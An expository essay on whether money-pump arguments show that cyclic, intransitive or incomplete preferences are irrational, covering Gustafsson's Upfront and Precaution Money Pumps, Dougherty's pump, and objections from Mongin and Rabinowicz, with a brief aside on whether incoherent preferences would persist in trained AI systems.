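# Do money pumps count against incoherent agents that never act on their incoherence?

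## Preferences, incoherence and what it is to be exploitable

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable by an agent's own preferences, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Decision theorists use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The best-known case dates from 1955. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of such arguments, opens with it.

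A university offers a candidate a choice of three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. The dean knows these preferences and takes bribes. The candidate starts with A and pays $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. He is now $60 poorer with the contract he started with, and the dean can offer him C again.

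Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the original money pump in 1955, with a victim called Mr. S. who makes payments of $25, and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Their paper, *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, first raises an objection to Mr. S. that doesn't depend on a dishonest dean taking his money. On its account, a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever contract he takes, he would prefer one of the others. This objection does require an occasion on which he must choose among all three contracts at once.

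The story alone does not show that the candidate is irrational. By Gustafsson's definition, a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality has to show that an otherwise rational agent who violates the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what decisions it faced. The candidate learns of each offer only when the dean makes it, and losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality.

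A decision tree is a diagram of the choices ahead, with a node for every choice and a branch for every option. If the dean stops after three offers, the tree has three nodes and four endings: A for nothing, C for $20, B for $40, or A for $60. A candidate who has seen the tree can use backward induction, which means reasoning from the last node back to the first. At the last node he would pay to exchange B for A, so accepting the second exchange would leave him with A for $60. He would rather have C for $20, so he buys C and stops there. He has paid $20 for a contract he prefers to his old one, which is an ordinary purchase. Foresight protects him from this series of offers, but *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a series that works even against agents who look ahead.

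### Ranking, indifference and gaps

An agent strictly prefers one option to another when it ranks the first above the second, as the candidate ranks the full professorship above the associate one. An agent is indifferent between two options when it ranks them equally, so that any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. For example, someone indifferent between two identical ten-dollar notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny.

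Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can survive a small improvement to one of the options. In Gustafsson's example, a person cannot compare an apple with an orange because their qualities differ, and so neither prefers one of them nor is indifferent. If a penny is added to the apple, this person may still have no preference. Gustafsson stipulates that gaps are insensitive to at least some small changes, because otherwise nothing in practice would distinguish a gap from indifference. On his view, a person has a gap between two options only if comparing them would still leave them unranked, so not having compared them yet is not enough.

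A souring of an option A, written A−, is a version of A that is worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. For anyone who likes money, contract A less a bribe is a souring of contract A. An agent indifferent to money would lose nothing by handing it over, so an exploiter would have to find something else the agent cares about. *Risk*, a textbook chapter, presents a version of the pump that costs the agent a penny a trade, and it locates the fault in choosing a dominated strategy, one with a strictly worse result than another available to the agent.

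Philosophers disagree about what a preference is, and the disagreement bears directly on agents that never act on their preferences. If a preference were just a particular choice, an agent that never made incoherent choices would have no incoherent preferences to criticise. Davidson and colleagues saw a problem with that view. Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, and each might reflect a rational ranking that he holds only at that moment, so nobody could ever establish how he ranks more than two options. They thought it more plausible to treat preferences as dispositions that last over a period, with choices as evidence for them. Gustafsson also speaks of a disposition, but one to form a mental ranking when comparing two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists regard preference as a kind of judgement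 that explains dispositions to choose but is not identical with them. If preferences are judgements or mental rankings, an agent can have cyclic preferences without ever making a trade.

### Expected utility theory and its axioms

Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of how an agent should rank uncertain options. It applies to prospects, each of which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each outcome. An agent conforms to the theory if there is some function u, assigning a number to every outcome, such that the agent ranks one prospect at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great. For a prospect with outcomes o₁ to oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

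EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four conditions on preferences guarantee that such a function exists. These are the axioms.

1. Completeness: the agent ranks every two options, by preference or indifference, and has no preferential gaps. The person with the apple and the orange violates it.
2. Transitivity: an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. The candidate violates it.
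3. Independence: if the agent prefers one prospect to another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both does not change that.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some lottery between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other lottery between A and C.

Preferences can violate transitivity without being cyclic. For example, suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and likes sweetness, but cannot taste the difference that a single lump of sugar makes. This person is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, yet prefers three to one.

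Violations of Independence are harder to spot. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, so as not to risk getting nothing, but who also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each. No utility function fits both preferences. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires that u($1M) > ½u($3M). The second requires that ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), which means that ½u($3M) > u($1M) and contradicts the first.

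A person violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for the other three axioms but concedes that his argument for continuity is only "almost" a money-pump argument. He can show that the violator would pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, which is almost, but not quite, paying for nothing.

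An agent is incoherent if its preferences violate at least one of the four axioms, though whether violating completeness counts as incoherence is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many think rationality constrains only the judgements an agent has, and does not require it to have a judgement about every pair. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, instead require preferences to be coherently extendible, meaning that the gaps could be filled without breaking any condition that rationality does impose. The person with the apple and the orange passes this test, but the candidate fails it because no added preference will remove his cycle.

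Davidson and colleagues defended completeness differently. They wondered whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and answered that the axiom covers only a given set of options, which we can limit to comparable ones. That saves the axiom but gives no guidance to someone who has to choose between options outside the set.

### Exploitable, likely to be exploited, exploited

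Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, divides the classic argument into two steps, from cyclic preferences to exploitability and from exploitability to irrationality. Critics have disputed both steps, and a strict definition of exploitability makes either dispute easier to follow.

An agent is exploitable if some possible series of offers would pump it, whether or not anyone ever makes those offers. If such a series exists, the candidate was exploitable before he walked into the dean's office, and would have been just as exploitable under an honest dean. His chance of meeting such a series is a separate matter, and depends mostly on whether anyone else knows his ranking, can supply all three contracts and is willing to take his money. He is exploited only once a pump has worked on him. In the dean's office, that happens when he pays the third $20, since until then he has only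 bought contracts he preferred to the ones he gave up.

An agent's record of avoiding exploitation is poor evidence that it can't be exploited. A candidate with incoherent preferences may go forty years without losing money because no dean has tried to exploit him. Withstanding one series of offers doesn't prove much either, because an agent with enough foresight to avoid losing to the dean may still lose to a better-designed money pump.

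Gustafsson holds that any payment is enough for the argument, because being exploited signals irrationality regardless of the amount. He also says that the argument does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. To judge whether the preferences are worth worrying about in practice, we need to know both the odds of a loss and its size. If the candidate had a one in a thousand chance of meeting the dean and losing $60, his expected loss would be six cents.

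### Three ways of never acting on a preference

There are at least three ways an agent can have incoherent preferences and never lose anything because of them, and a defence that works for one may be useless for another.

An agent that would accept the offers is exploitable even if no one ever makes them, and anyone who defends the agent has to grant this. A defender must therefore reject Mongin's second step, by denying that a loss in a situation the agent will never face counts against it in its actual situation. Gustafsson replies that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether an agent is rational should not depend on the circumstances it happens to be in. More information about how the agent would choose will not settle this disagreement, since both sides accept that it would take the trades.

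In other cases the agent follows a rule of choice that stops it from acting on its cyclic preferences. The candidate might decide at the outset to keep contract A, and then refuse every exchange although he still prefers C. His ranking is as cyclic as before, but the dean gets nothing from him, so the case challenges the step from cyclic preferences to exploitability. Resolute choice means carrying out an earlier plan even where one would choose otherwise if starting afresh. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments. He objects to the simplest version because the agent chooses against the preference it has, all things considered, at the moment of choice. An agent with a preferential gap can better answer this objection, because it has no preference between the two options to override. The dispute over these rules is about whether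 a rational agent could follow them, so the rarity of exploiters like the dean is irrelevant to it.

The preference may also change when someone tests it. Asked for his second $20, the candidate might think again and conclude that rank matters more to him than he had supposed. If Mr. S. had changed his mind about the full and the assistant professorship after his first two choices, his choices would no longer be evidence of a cycle, and Davidson and colleagues would reconsider their verdict on him. The case looks different if he did have the cycle and gave it up to stop losing money. Gustafsson says of such revisions that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If an agent has to abandon a set of preferences to escape exploitation, those preferences still seem irrational. He is equally untroubled by the finding that people do not let themselves be pumped continuously,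 since people who revise their preferences seem to him to have learned the lesson. To judge such a case, one has to know which preferences the agent had, when, and why they changed.

Three questions about such an agent remain open. The first is whether its preference is irrational. If Gustafsson's premises hold, the answer does not depend on how often anyone runs a money pump. The second is whether the preference is costly, which depends almost entirely on how often the agent meets money pumps and how much it loses to them. The third is whether an incoherent preference will persist in a trained AI system, whose preferences, if it has any, come largely from training. The forum essay *There are no coherence theorems* quotes claims that incoherent agents are vulnerable to money pumps and that agents which maximise utility are inevitable. Inferring the second claim from the first requires assuming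 that something in training acts against the incoherence. Whether anything does is an empirical question, and an AI system that never meets a money pump in training will not learn from losing money to one.

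## The money pump against cyclic and other intransitive preferences

The candidate avoided being money-pumped in the dean's office by looking ahead. A money-pump argument against his preferences therefore needs a series of offers that leaves him poorer even if he knows the whole series in advance. Nobody found such a series for more than forty years.

Davidson and colleagues had Mr. S. pay repeatedly, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that one payment is enough. In their simplified version, the agent starts with A, exchanges it for C, exchanges C for B, and pays only at the end, when it exchanges B for A− (A minus a small payment). As before, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also prefers A− to B, because the payment is small, and C to A−, because it prefers C even to A. If it accepts each offer without looking ahead, it ends with A−, although it could have kept A by refusing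 the first exchange.

An agent that knows all three offers can protect itself by backward induction, as the candidate did. It foresees that accepting the second offer would leave it with A−, so it stops at C and, in this version, pays nothing.

This protection comes from accurately predicting one's own later choices, and making a plan without that prediction is not enough. Gustafsson describes a naive agent that considers every outcome it could reach, picks a plan that leads to an acceptable one, and never asks whether it will follow the plan. Such an agent might plan to stop at B. But once it holds B, A is no longer available and it prefers A− to B, so it pays.

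Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), describes a pump that exploits an agent with cyclic preferences even if the agent has foresight. He had argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump, and he reports that the claim that cyclic preferences make an agent exploitable had become widely rejected. He found the new pump in the autumn of 1997. Its exploiter is persistent: he makes three offers, and if the agent refuses one, he makes the same offer again. Whatever the agent holds at the third offer, it accepts the exchange, because it prefers what it would get. Reasoning backward from there, the agent sees that accepting the first exchange leads to A− and refusing it leads to B. It prefers A−, so it makes all three exchanges and pays.

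A weakness of this pump is that an agent reasoning backward through it must assume that it would choose rationally even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson gives an example of an agent that doesn't assume this. It expects that accepting the first exchange would leave it with C, because it would make a mistake later, and that refusing would leave it with B. It prefers B to C, so it should refuse. Accepting would then be irrational, and the mistake it predicts would follow only an irrational choice. Its expectations are consistent, and rationality hardly requires an agent to keep trusting itself after it has chosen irrationally.

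### The Upfront Money Pump

The pump that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published in 2020 reverses the order of the offers and ends the series as soon as the agent accepts one. Applied to the dean's office, it starts with the candidate holding contract A. The dean first says he will make no more offers if the candidate pays him $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers him B for A. If he refuses that, the dean offers him C for A. A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps A and all his money.

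| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A− | B | Accept |
| Second | B | C | Accept |
| Third | C | A | Accept |

The table has to be read from the bottom. At the third offer the candidate would take C, because he prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first is a choice between A− and B, and he prefers A−, so he pays $20 and keeps the contract he already had.

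The transaction is odd because the candidate gets nothing for his money except an end to the offers. But he predicts that he would otherwise take B, and he prefers A at a small price to B. Some critics object that he never had the chance to keep A for free, since he could not make his later self refuse the other two contracts. Gustafsson accepts that the payment seems rational given the preferences, but he is criticizing the preferences themselves, whose cyclic structure prevents the candidate from keeping A for free.

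Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a decision tree BI-terminating if the choice that backward induction prescribes at each node ends the series. Their own tree is BI-terminating, so a candidate who reasons backward pays at the first offer and never gets the second. The argument can therefore use a much weaker assumption about his later rationality, namely that he stays rational, and goes on trusting himself, at points he can reach by rational choices.

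The proof goes by contradiction. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then the candidate is still rational at the second. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. Then he expects to take C at the third. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer was not rational, and he would take B instead. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, which he likes less than A−, so refusing it was not rational either, which contradicts the first supposition. The proof never depends on what he would think or do after a mistake.

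No such proof is available for the persistent exploiter. Such a proof would have to show that accepting the first exchange leads to A−. But accepting might be the irrational choice, and after an irrational choice the agent might do anything.

The pump also works on agents that escape the first objection of Davidson and colleagues, who argued that Mr. S. has no acceptable choice when all three contracts are available. Rabinowicz observes that some cycles do leave the agent an acceptable choice, and calls them benign. For example, someone who compares three flats by rent, size and distance, and in each pair prefers the flat that wins on two of the three counts, can end up with a cycle. If all three flats are available, this person may reasonably regard them as equally worthy of choice. Benign cycles are still exploitable, because in a pump the agent faces only two options at a time.

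The pump also works on longer cycles of any length. The exploiter first asks for a small payment to go away, then offers the other options in turn, from the second to the last. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a ruinous version, in which the three options are offered repeatedly and the price rises by a cent at each step. The decision tree contains about a hundred million offers, and the agent pays $1,000,000.02 at the first one.

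The ruinous version works only if, however much the options cost, the agent still prefers each option to the next when the preferred one costs one cent more. The candidate's preferences would probably stop being cyclic long before he was ruined. He puts rank above $500 when his salary is $5,000, but he might well prefer the $500 if he were deep in debt. His preferences expose him to a small loss, but this does not show that they could ruin him.

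### What the argument assumes

Four premises take the argument from a cycle to a payment that looks irrational.

1. An agent that prefers one option to another will pay some price for it, however small. Otherwise the candidate could prefer A to B and still refuse to give up a cent for it, and the dean would earn nothing.
2. Decision-tree separability: only what the agent can still reach bears on what it is rational to choose now. At the third offer, the candidate must compare C with A as if he had just walked in.
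3. The agent uses backward induction, at least at points that it can reach without choosing irrationally.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.

Gustafsson needs two more assumptions to reach his conclusion. The first is that the series of offers is possible. The second is his claim that there is no rational luck, which extends the verdict to situations where nobody makes the offers. This second assumption has been both criticised and defended.

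The first premise excludes some agents, though it looks modest. For example, someone who uses rank only to break ties between jobs with equal salaries prefers the higher rank but would give up no salary for it. An exploiter would have to take something that matters even less to this person than rank does.

Separability is more controversial. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, questions whether arguments with such restrictive assumptions can establish that preferences ought to be acyclic, though it does not defend cyclic preferences. "Memoryless" is a little too strong, because the candidate may remember everything that happened in the office as long as his memories don't affect how he ranks his remaining options. An agent that follows resolute choice rejects this condition.

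### A pump without predictions

In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Dougherty tries to do without the third premise. His agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She starts with a pint of each. A seller offers her three swaps: a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate.

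Jones does better by her own preferences if she accepts the first swap, whatever she does about the other two. Suppose she will accept both of those. If she also accepts the first, she ends with one pint of each flavour and a little less money. If she refuses it, she ends with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. Accepting therefore gives her a pint of strawberry instead of the extra pint of vanilla and the money, and she prefers the strawberry. The same comparison favours accepting under the other three combinations of later choices, and similar comparisons favour accepting the second and third swaps. So she accepts all three, and ends with the ice cream she started with and less money.

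This is dominance reasoning, in which an option is better if it gives a preferred result whatever else happens. Jones does not need to predict her own choices, rational or not. Her situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma against herself, in which each acceptance is better for her on its own but three acceptances are worse than three refusals.

Dougherty acknowledges that the pump works only if Jones's preferences between flavours stay the same however much ice cream she has. It therefore fails against Smith, who ranks single pints in a cycle but has transitive preferences once he has two. It also fails when the options are indivisible. The candidate cannot hold three contracts at once, so the dean could not use this pump on him.

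Jones's choices must also be causally independent. If refusing the first swap would cause her to refuse the others, she should compare accepting all three with refusing all three, and she prefers refusing. Dougherty thinks her choices are independent if they leave her preferences unchanged and she chooses solely on the basis of those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because one choice could make her irrational later, and she might then turn down a swap precisely because she prefers it. Their own pump covers more kinds of option, but it requires some trust in the agent's rationality.

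John Cantwell's pump also does not rely on backward induction. The agent first chooses which of three decisions to face: A− or B, B− or C, or C− or A. It prefers the first option in every pair, so it always ends up paying for something it could have had for free by choosing a different decision. But an agent that began with A may finish with C−, which it prefers to A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz deny that this is exploitation, since the agent may be better off than before and possibly nobody has profited.

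### Describing the outcomes more finely

All these pumps treat A− as the same outcome regardless of how the agent got it. The candidate can object that he prefers A− to B, but prefers B to A− *when he could have kept A*. He then refuses the dean's first offer in the Upfront Money Pump, and his ranking no longer contains a cycle, because A− when he could have kept A is a different outcome from A− when he couldn't.

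Defenders of transitivity have used the same device. Davidson and colleagues considered someone who prefers x to y and y to z at one time, and z to x later. They answered that x at the later time is a different alternative from x at the earlier time, so there is no cycle. Without some limit on such redescriptions, no sequence of choices could violate transitivity.

Gustafsson limits how finely outcomes can be individuated by counting two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. He tests this principle on a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but who prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only two options, because staying would then be cowardly. It is reasonable to care about being a coward, so staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one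 are different outcomes. The other available options don't make outcomes different in themselves, because it isn't reasonable to care about them for their own sake. When outcomes are described this way, the person's preferences aren't cyclic.

By the same principle, A− and A−-when-I-could-have-kept-A are one outcome if rationality requires indifference between them, and Gustafsson argues that it does. In the standard pump, the agent pays at the last offer, when A is no longer available. That A was once available for free should not matter by then, because the lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

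The Upfront Money Pump is harder for Gustafsson, because at the first offer the candidate still holds A and has lost nothing. He replies that the candidate can foresee that his later choices will lose him A, and so should treat that loss as a cost that will be sunk. But the candidate would lose A only through his own choices, and he might reasonably think that a loss he can still avoid is not sunk. Gustafsson acknowledges that his restriction on rational preferences is substantive, and a purely formal decision theory would not impose it. Someone who thinks an agent may rationally care about whether it had to pay can accept every step of the backward induction and still reject the verdict on the candidate.

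### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

The Upfront Money Pump fails against the coffee drinker, who likes sweetness but cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar. Call three lumps A, one lump B and two lumps C. The drinker prefers A to B, but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A. Starting with three lumps, the drinker may accept or refuse the last offer, which is two lumps. Either result is at least as good as one lump and may be better, so the drinker refuses one lump at the second offer. The drinker refuses to pay at the first offer for the same kind of reason.

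Davidson and colleagues had already argued that, in such cases, someone who thinks neighbouring members of a sequence are equal in value will swap his way from the first to the last, although he believes the first is better. However, indifference only permits each swap, so the drinker could also decline them all and keep three lumps.

One remedy is to use small payments to turn the indifferences into preferences. Suppose the drinker also dislikes paying, though less than he dislikes losing sweetness he can taste. He can have three lumps for two cents, two lumps for one cent, or one lump for free. He prefers three lumps to one, because he can taste the difference and it is worth more than two cents to him. He prefers one lump to two, because they taste the same and the single lump is cheaper. He prefers two lumps to three for the same reason. These preferences are cyclic, and the Upfront Money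 Pump works on them.

Gustafsson admits that this move relies on a case of transitivity, which is part of what the argument is meant to prove. It assumes that an agent who is indifferent between C and A, and who prefers A to A−, must prefer C to A−. But someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson answers that indifference which survives a small cost behaves like a preferential gap, and that the money pump he uses against gaps also works against such an agent.

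A second remedy does not assume transitivity among the options themselves. In 1987 George Schumm imagined three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. Within each colour, a person cannot tell neighbouring shades apart but can tell the extremes apart and prefers one of them. If this person prefers any box that is better in one colour and equal in the others, their preferences among the boxes can form a cycle. But the argument applies only to someone with intransitive preferences in three separate respects, and the coffee drinker has them in only one.

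In 2010 Gustafsson replaced the three colours with three events, exactly one of which will happen. He then built three gambles out of the original options:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

If event 1 happens, gamble 1 gives the coffee drinker three lumps and gamble 2 gives one, and the drinker prefers three. In the other two events, the drinker is indifferent between what the two gambles give. By a dominance principle, a gamble that is never worse than another and is better in some event with a positive probability is the better gamble, so the drinker prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2. For the same reason, the drinker prefers gamble 2 to gamble 3, which is worse in event 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, which is worse in event 2. The drinker's preferences among the gambles form a cycle, even though those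 among the cups of coffee did not, and an exploiter can use the gambles to pump the drinker.

The argument now depends on the dominance principle. If the three events are equally likely, all three gambles give the same chances of one, two and three lumps. A drinker who cares only about those chances would be indifferent between the gambles and have no cycle to exploit. This drinker would have to reject the principle, and so deny that a gamble is better if it sometimes gives a better cup and never a worse one.

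Mongin accepts the principle, and calls the 2010 argument "by no means invalid" but "restricted in scope". His milder objection is that the agent's own beliefs about probability are what count, even if the exploiter says that a roulette wheel will decide which event happens. If the drinker is convinced that event 1 cannot occur, the drinker loses the reason for preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2, and the cycle breaks.

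Mongin thinks the other objection goes deeper, because an agent's preferences may depend on which event happens. He describes a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso for next year, who does not know what condition he will be in. He will find all three climbs equally dull if his condition is excellent and equally horrendous if it is mediocre. He will have preferences like the coffee drinker's, with one strict preference between the highest peak and the lowest, only if his condition is fair. The pump requires a strict preference in each of the three events, but the climber has a strict preference in only one. A roulette wheel does not help, since his condition remains uncertain whichever colour comes up.

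How much this limits the argument again depends on how finely we describe outcomes. In his 2022 book, Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of everything the agent cares about. On that definition, climbing Mont Blanc in fair condition and climbing it in mediocre condition are different outcomes, and an exploiter could build the gambles only from climbs in fair condition. But the exploiter would have to guarantee the climber fair condition, which nobody can do in practice.

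Mongin's objection does not apply to the method of small payments, which involves no events. Suppose that next year has come, the climber knows that he is in fair condition, and a small fee is enough to decide his preference between climbs that he otherwise ranks equally. An exploiter can then produce the cycle that the pump requires by charging a little for Monte Rosa, slightly more for Mont Blanc, and nothing for Gran Paradiso.

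## The money pump against incomplete preferences

Small fees turned the coffee drinker's indifferences into preferences, but they need not do the same to a preferential gap. Suppose the person who cannot rank an apple and an orange has the apple and could have the orange instead. Call the apple A, the orange B, and the apple minus a penny A−. The person likes money, so they prefer A to A−. If they were indifferent between A and B, they would also prefer B to A−. But losing a penny doesn't make the fruits easier to compare, so the person has no preference between B and A− either.

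No utility function fits this person, because any function would assign each fruit a number and so rank one above the other or rank them equally. But *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the theorem linking the axioms to utility functions includes no claim that people who violate the axioms will lose anything. Showing a loss requires a money pump. The Upfront Money Pump does not work here, because the candidate paid the dean on the basis of preferring each contract to the next, and the person with the apple has no such preferences.

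### A pump that permits the loss

Gustafsson begins with what he calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. The person can keep the apple, or go on to a second choice between A− and the orange. Anyone who goes on and then picks A− has paid a penny for an apple they could have kept for free.

Foresight does not clearly prevent this. At the second choice the person prefers neither option, so picking either would not be irrational, and they cannot use backward induction to predict which one they will pick. Since they don't consider the orange worse than the apple, it may not seem irrational to go on.

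A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require each step toward the loss, and permitting if they only allow it. The pump against cycles is forcing. In the pump against incomplete preferences, the person with the apple can keep it, or go on and take the orange, without acting against any preference. If they take the orange, the exploiter has only swapped an orange for an apple, which may be no use to him. Gustafsson calls this pump "non-prohibiting" rather than permitting, because he thinks a gap makes neither option irrational but doesn't quite make either permitted. He adds that the difference does not matter here.

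This pump therefore shows only that someone with incomplete preferences might lose a penny. Anyone who objects to incomplete preferences still has to explain what is wrong with a person who could lose the penny this way but doesn't.

### The precaution rule

Gustafsson answers that the person should not have gone on. He defends a rule he calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent can take X now or go on to a choice between X− and Y. If the agent knows this and does not prefer Y to X−, rationality requires it to take X. Gustafsson derives the rule as follows, assuming that the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational.

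1. Suppose the person goes on and then picks A−. This sequence of choices is irrational, because they could have had A.
2. An irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice.
3. The second choice was not irrational. By decision-tree separability, only A− and the orange mattered at that point, and the person preferred neither.
4. So the first choice, to go on, was irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. So it is irrational to go on even for someone who will pick the orange.

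### The Precaution Money Pump

Someone who follows the rule keeps the apple in the Single-Souring Money Pump. The rule does not settle what to do in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, where the person must take one of two routes. One leads to a choice between A− and B, and the other to a choice between A and B−, the orange minus a penny. Either route may end in a soured version of a fruit that was available unsoured on the other, so caution gives no reason to prefer either. But this pump is not forcing, because the person is permitted to pick the unsoured fruit at the end of either route.

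In the Precaution Money Pump, the rule itself forces a payment. The person starts with the apple and knows the whole series of offers in advance. The exploiter first offers to end the series for a penny, which would leave the person with A−. If they refuse, he offers to end it for two pennies, which would leave them with A−−. If they refuse again, he offers the orange for the apple, and after a third refusal he offers B− for the apple. If they refuse all four offers, they keep A and all their money. The person has no preference between the orange and any version of the apple, or between A and B−.

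| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A− | A−− or B | Accept |
| Second | A−− | B | Either |
| Third | B | A or B− | Accept |
| Fourth | B− | A | Either |

At the fourth offer the person might accept or refuse. The third offer is therefore a choice between taking the orange at once and going on to a choice between A and B−. This is the Single-Souring Money Pump with the fruits reversed, so the precaution rule requires them to take the orange. That makes the second offer a choice between A−− and the orange, and again they might choose either. At the first offer they can take A− at once, or go on and end up with A−− or the orange. They prefer A− to A−− and do not prefer the orange to A−−, so the rule requires them to accept the first offer, paying a penny to keep the apple they already had.

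Gustafsson can show this without assuming that people trust themselves after an irrational choice. Suppose the person could rationally refuse the first three offers. They would still be rational at the fourth offer and might take either option there, so the rule required them to accept the third, which contradicts the supposition. At least one of the three refusals is therefore irrational. Next, suppose the first two refusals are rational. The third is then irrational, so the person would take the orange at the third offer and might either accept or refuse the second. In that case the rule required them to accept the first, which is again a contradiction. Finally, suppose only the first refusal is rational. The person would then accept the second offer and get A−−, which is worse than the A− they turned down. All three suppositions fail, so refusing the first offer is irrational.

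Like the pump against cycles, this one has a ruinous version. It repeats the series with gradually smaller payments and lets the person pay a large sum at the start to get out. It too works only if small changes in money don't alter the preferences.

### Is precaution required?

A person who refuses all four offers never acts against a preference. The candidate in the dean's office can't avoid doing so, because to keep contract A for free he has to turn down contract C, which he prefers. The pump against gaps is forcing only because the precaution rule forbids some of the refusals, so it depends on that rule much more than the pump against cycles depends on any of its assumptions.

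The rule looks odd for people who know their own habits. Someone who always keeps what they have when they prefer neither option, and knows this, can refuse all four offers fully confident of ending up with the apple, so it is unclear what they would be guarding against. Gustafsson replies that his derivation makes no assumption about what people believe they will choose, so it covers people who are certain as well as people in doubt. He gives a second defence of precaution, which he considers slightly less conclusive: going on can't lead to anything better than what one could have at once, and it might lead to something worse. That defence is persuasive when people don't know what they will pick, but for someone who does know, the case for the rule depends on the derivation.

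The derivation depends most on separability. Without it, the irrational choice could be the second one, where the person picks A− although they could have had A. One way to reach that verdict is forward induction, which means choosing on the assumption that one's earlier choices were rational. If it was rational to give up the apple, it must have been for the orange, so the person should now take the orange. Gustafsson objects that the apple is by then out of reach, and having turned it down is a sunk cost. A defender of gaps can answer that the person has no preference between the remaining options, so letting the past decide overrides no preference, and that they could adopt a rule of refusing anything worse than what they have already turned down.

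Gustafsson supports the fourth step by asking which choice a person who ended up with A− should regret. He thinks it is the first, because at the second they turned down only an orange that they did not prefer to A−. But a person who went on and took the orange has nothing to regret. The fifth step extends the verdict of irrationality to this person. Gustafsson did not accept that step in 2016, when he argued that going on was irrational only if the person later picked A−. He has since concluded that what people will do later cannot determine whether their present choice is rational.

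That principle is plausible, since a reckless bet does not become sensible when it wins. However, it implies only that we must judge the first choice of the person who takes the orange and that of the person who picks A− the same way. Gustafsson starts from the person who picks A−, and so paid, and concludes that both were irrational to go on. Someone who starts from the person who takes the orange, and sees nothing wrong with exchanging an apple for an orange when one prefers neither, can conclude that neither person was irrational to go on and reject an earlier step of the argument instead.

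The second step is the obvious one to reject. In 2012 Rabinowicz offered a counterexample to it, in which a person is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts the orange first, then A, then A−. The other puts A first, then A−, then the orange. The first ranking favours exchanging A for the orange and the second favours exchanging the orange for A−, so neither exchange is irrational on its own, but making both leaves the person worse off on either ranking. Gustafsson notes that the first exchange looks reasonable only if the person ignores the second, and Rabinowicz has suggested adding that they firmly but wrongly expect to stop at the orange. Gustafsson's main reply is that nobody chooses a whole sequence at once, so if no single choice is irrational, rationality never guides the person away from the loss. This reply assumes that requirements of rationality have to guide people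 as they choose. Someone who uses them only to assess conduct afterwards would deny that.

People often pay to keep an option open and then don't use it, which can be reasonable. A traveller who buys a refundable ticket and flies as planned has not been foolish, because their plans might have changed. That reason doesn't apply to the first step here, since the person with the apple learns nothing between the two choices. If they enjoy having a choice, the apple with that enjoyment is a different outcome from A−, and the exploiter would have to charge more.

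One premise of the pump is that the person's gap survives a small loss on either side, because the pump uses soured apples and a soured orange. Gustafsson stipulates that a gap survives some souring. His claim that it survives souring on either side is a substantive assumption, which he supports by saying that whatever makes two options hard to compare should work in both directions.

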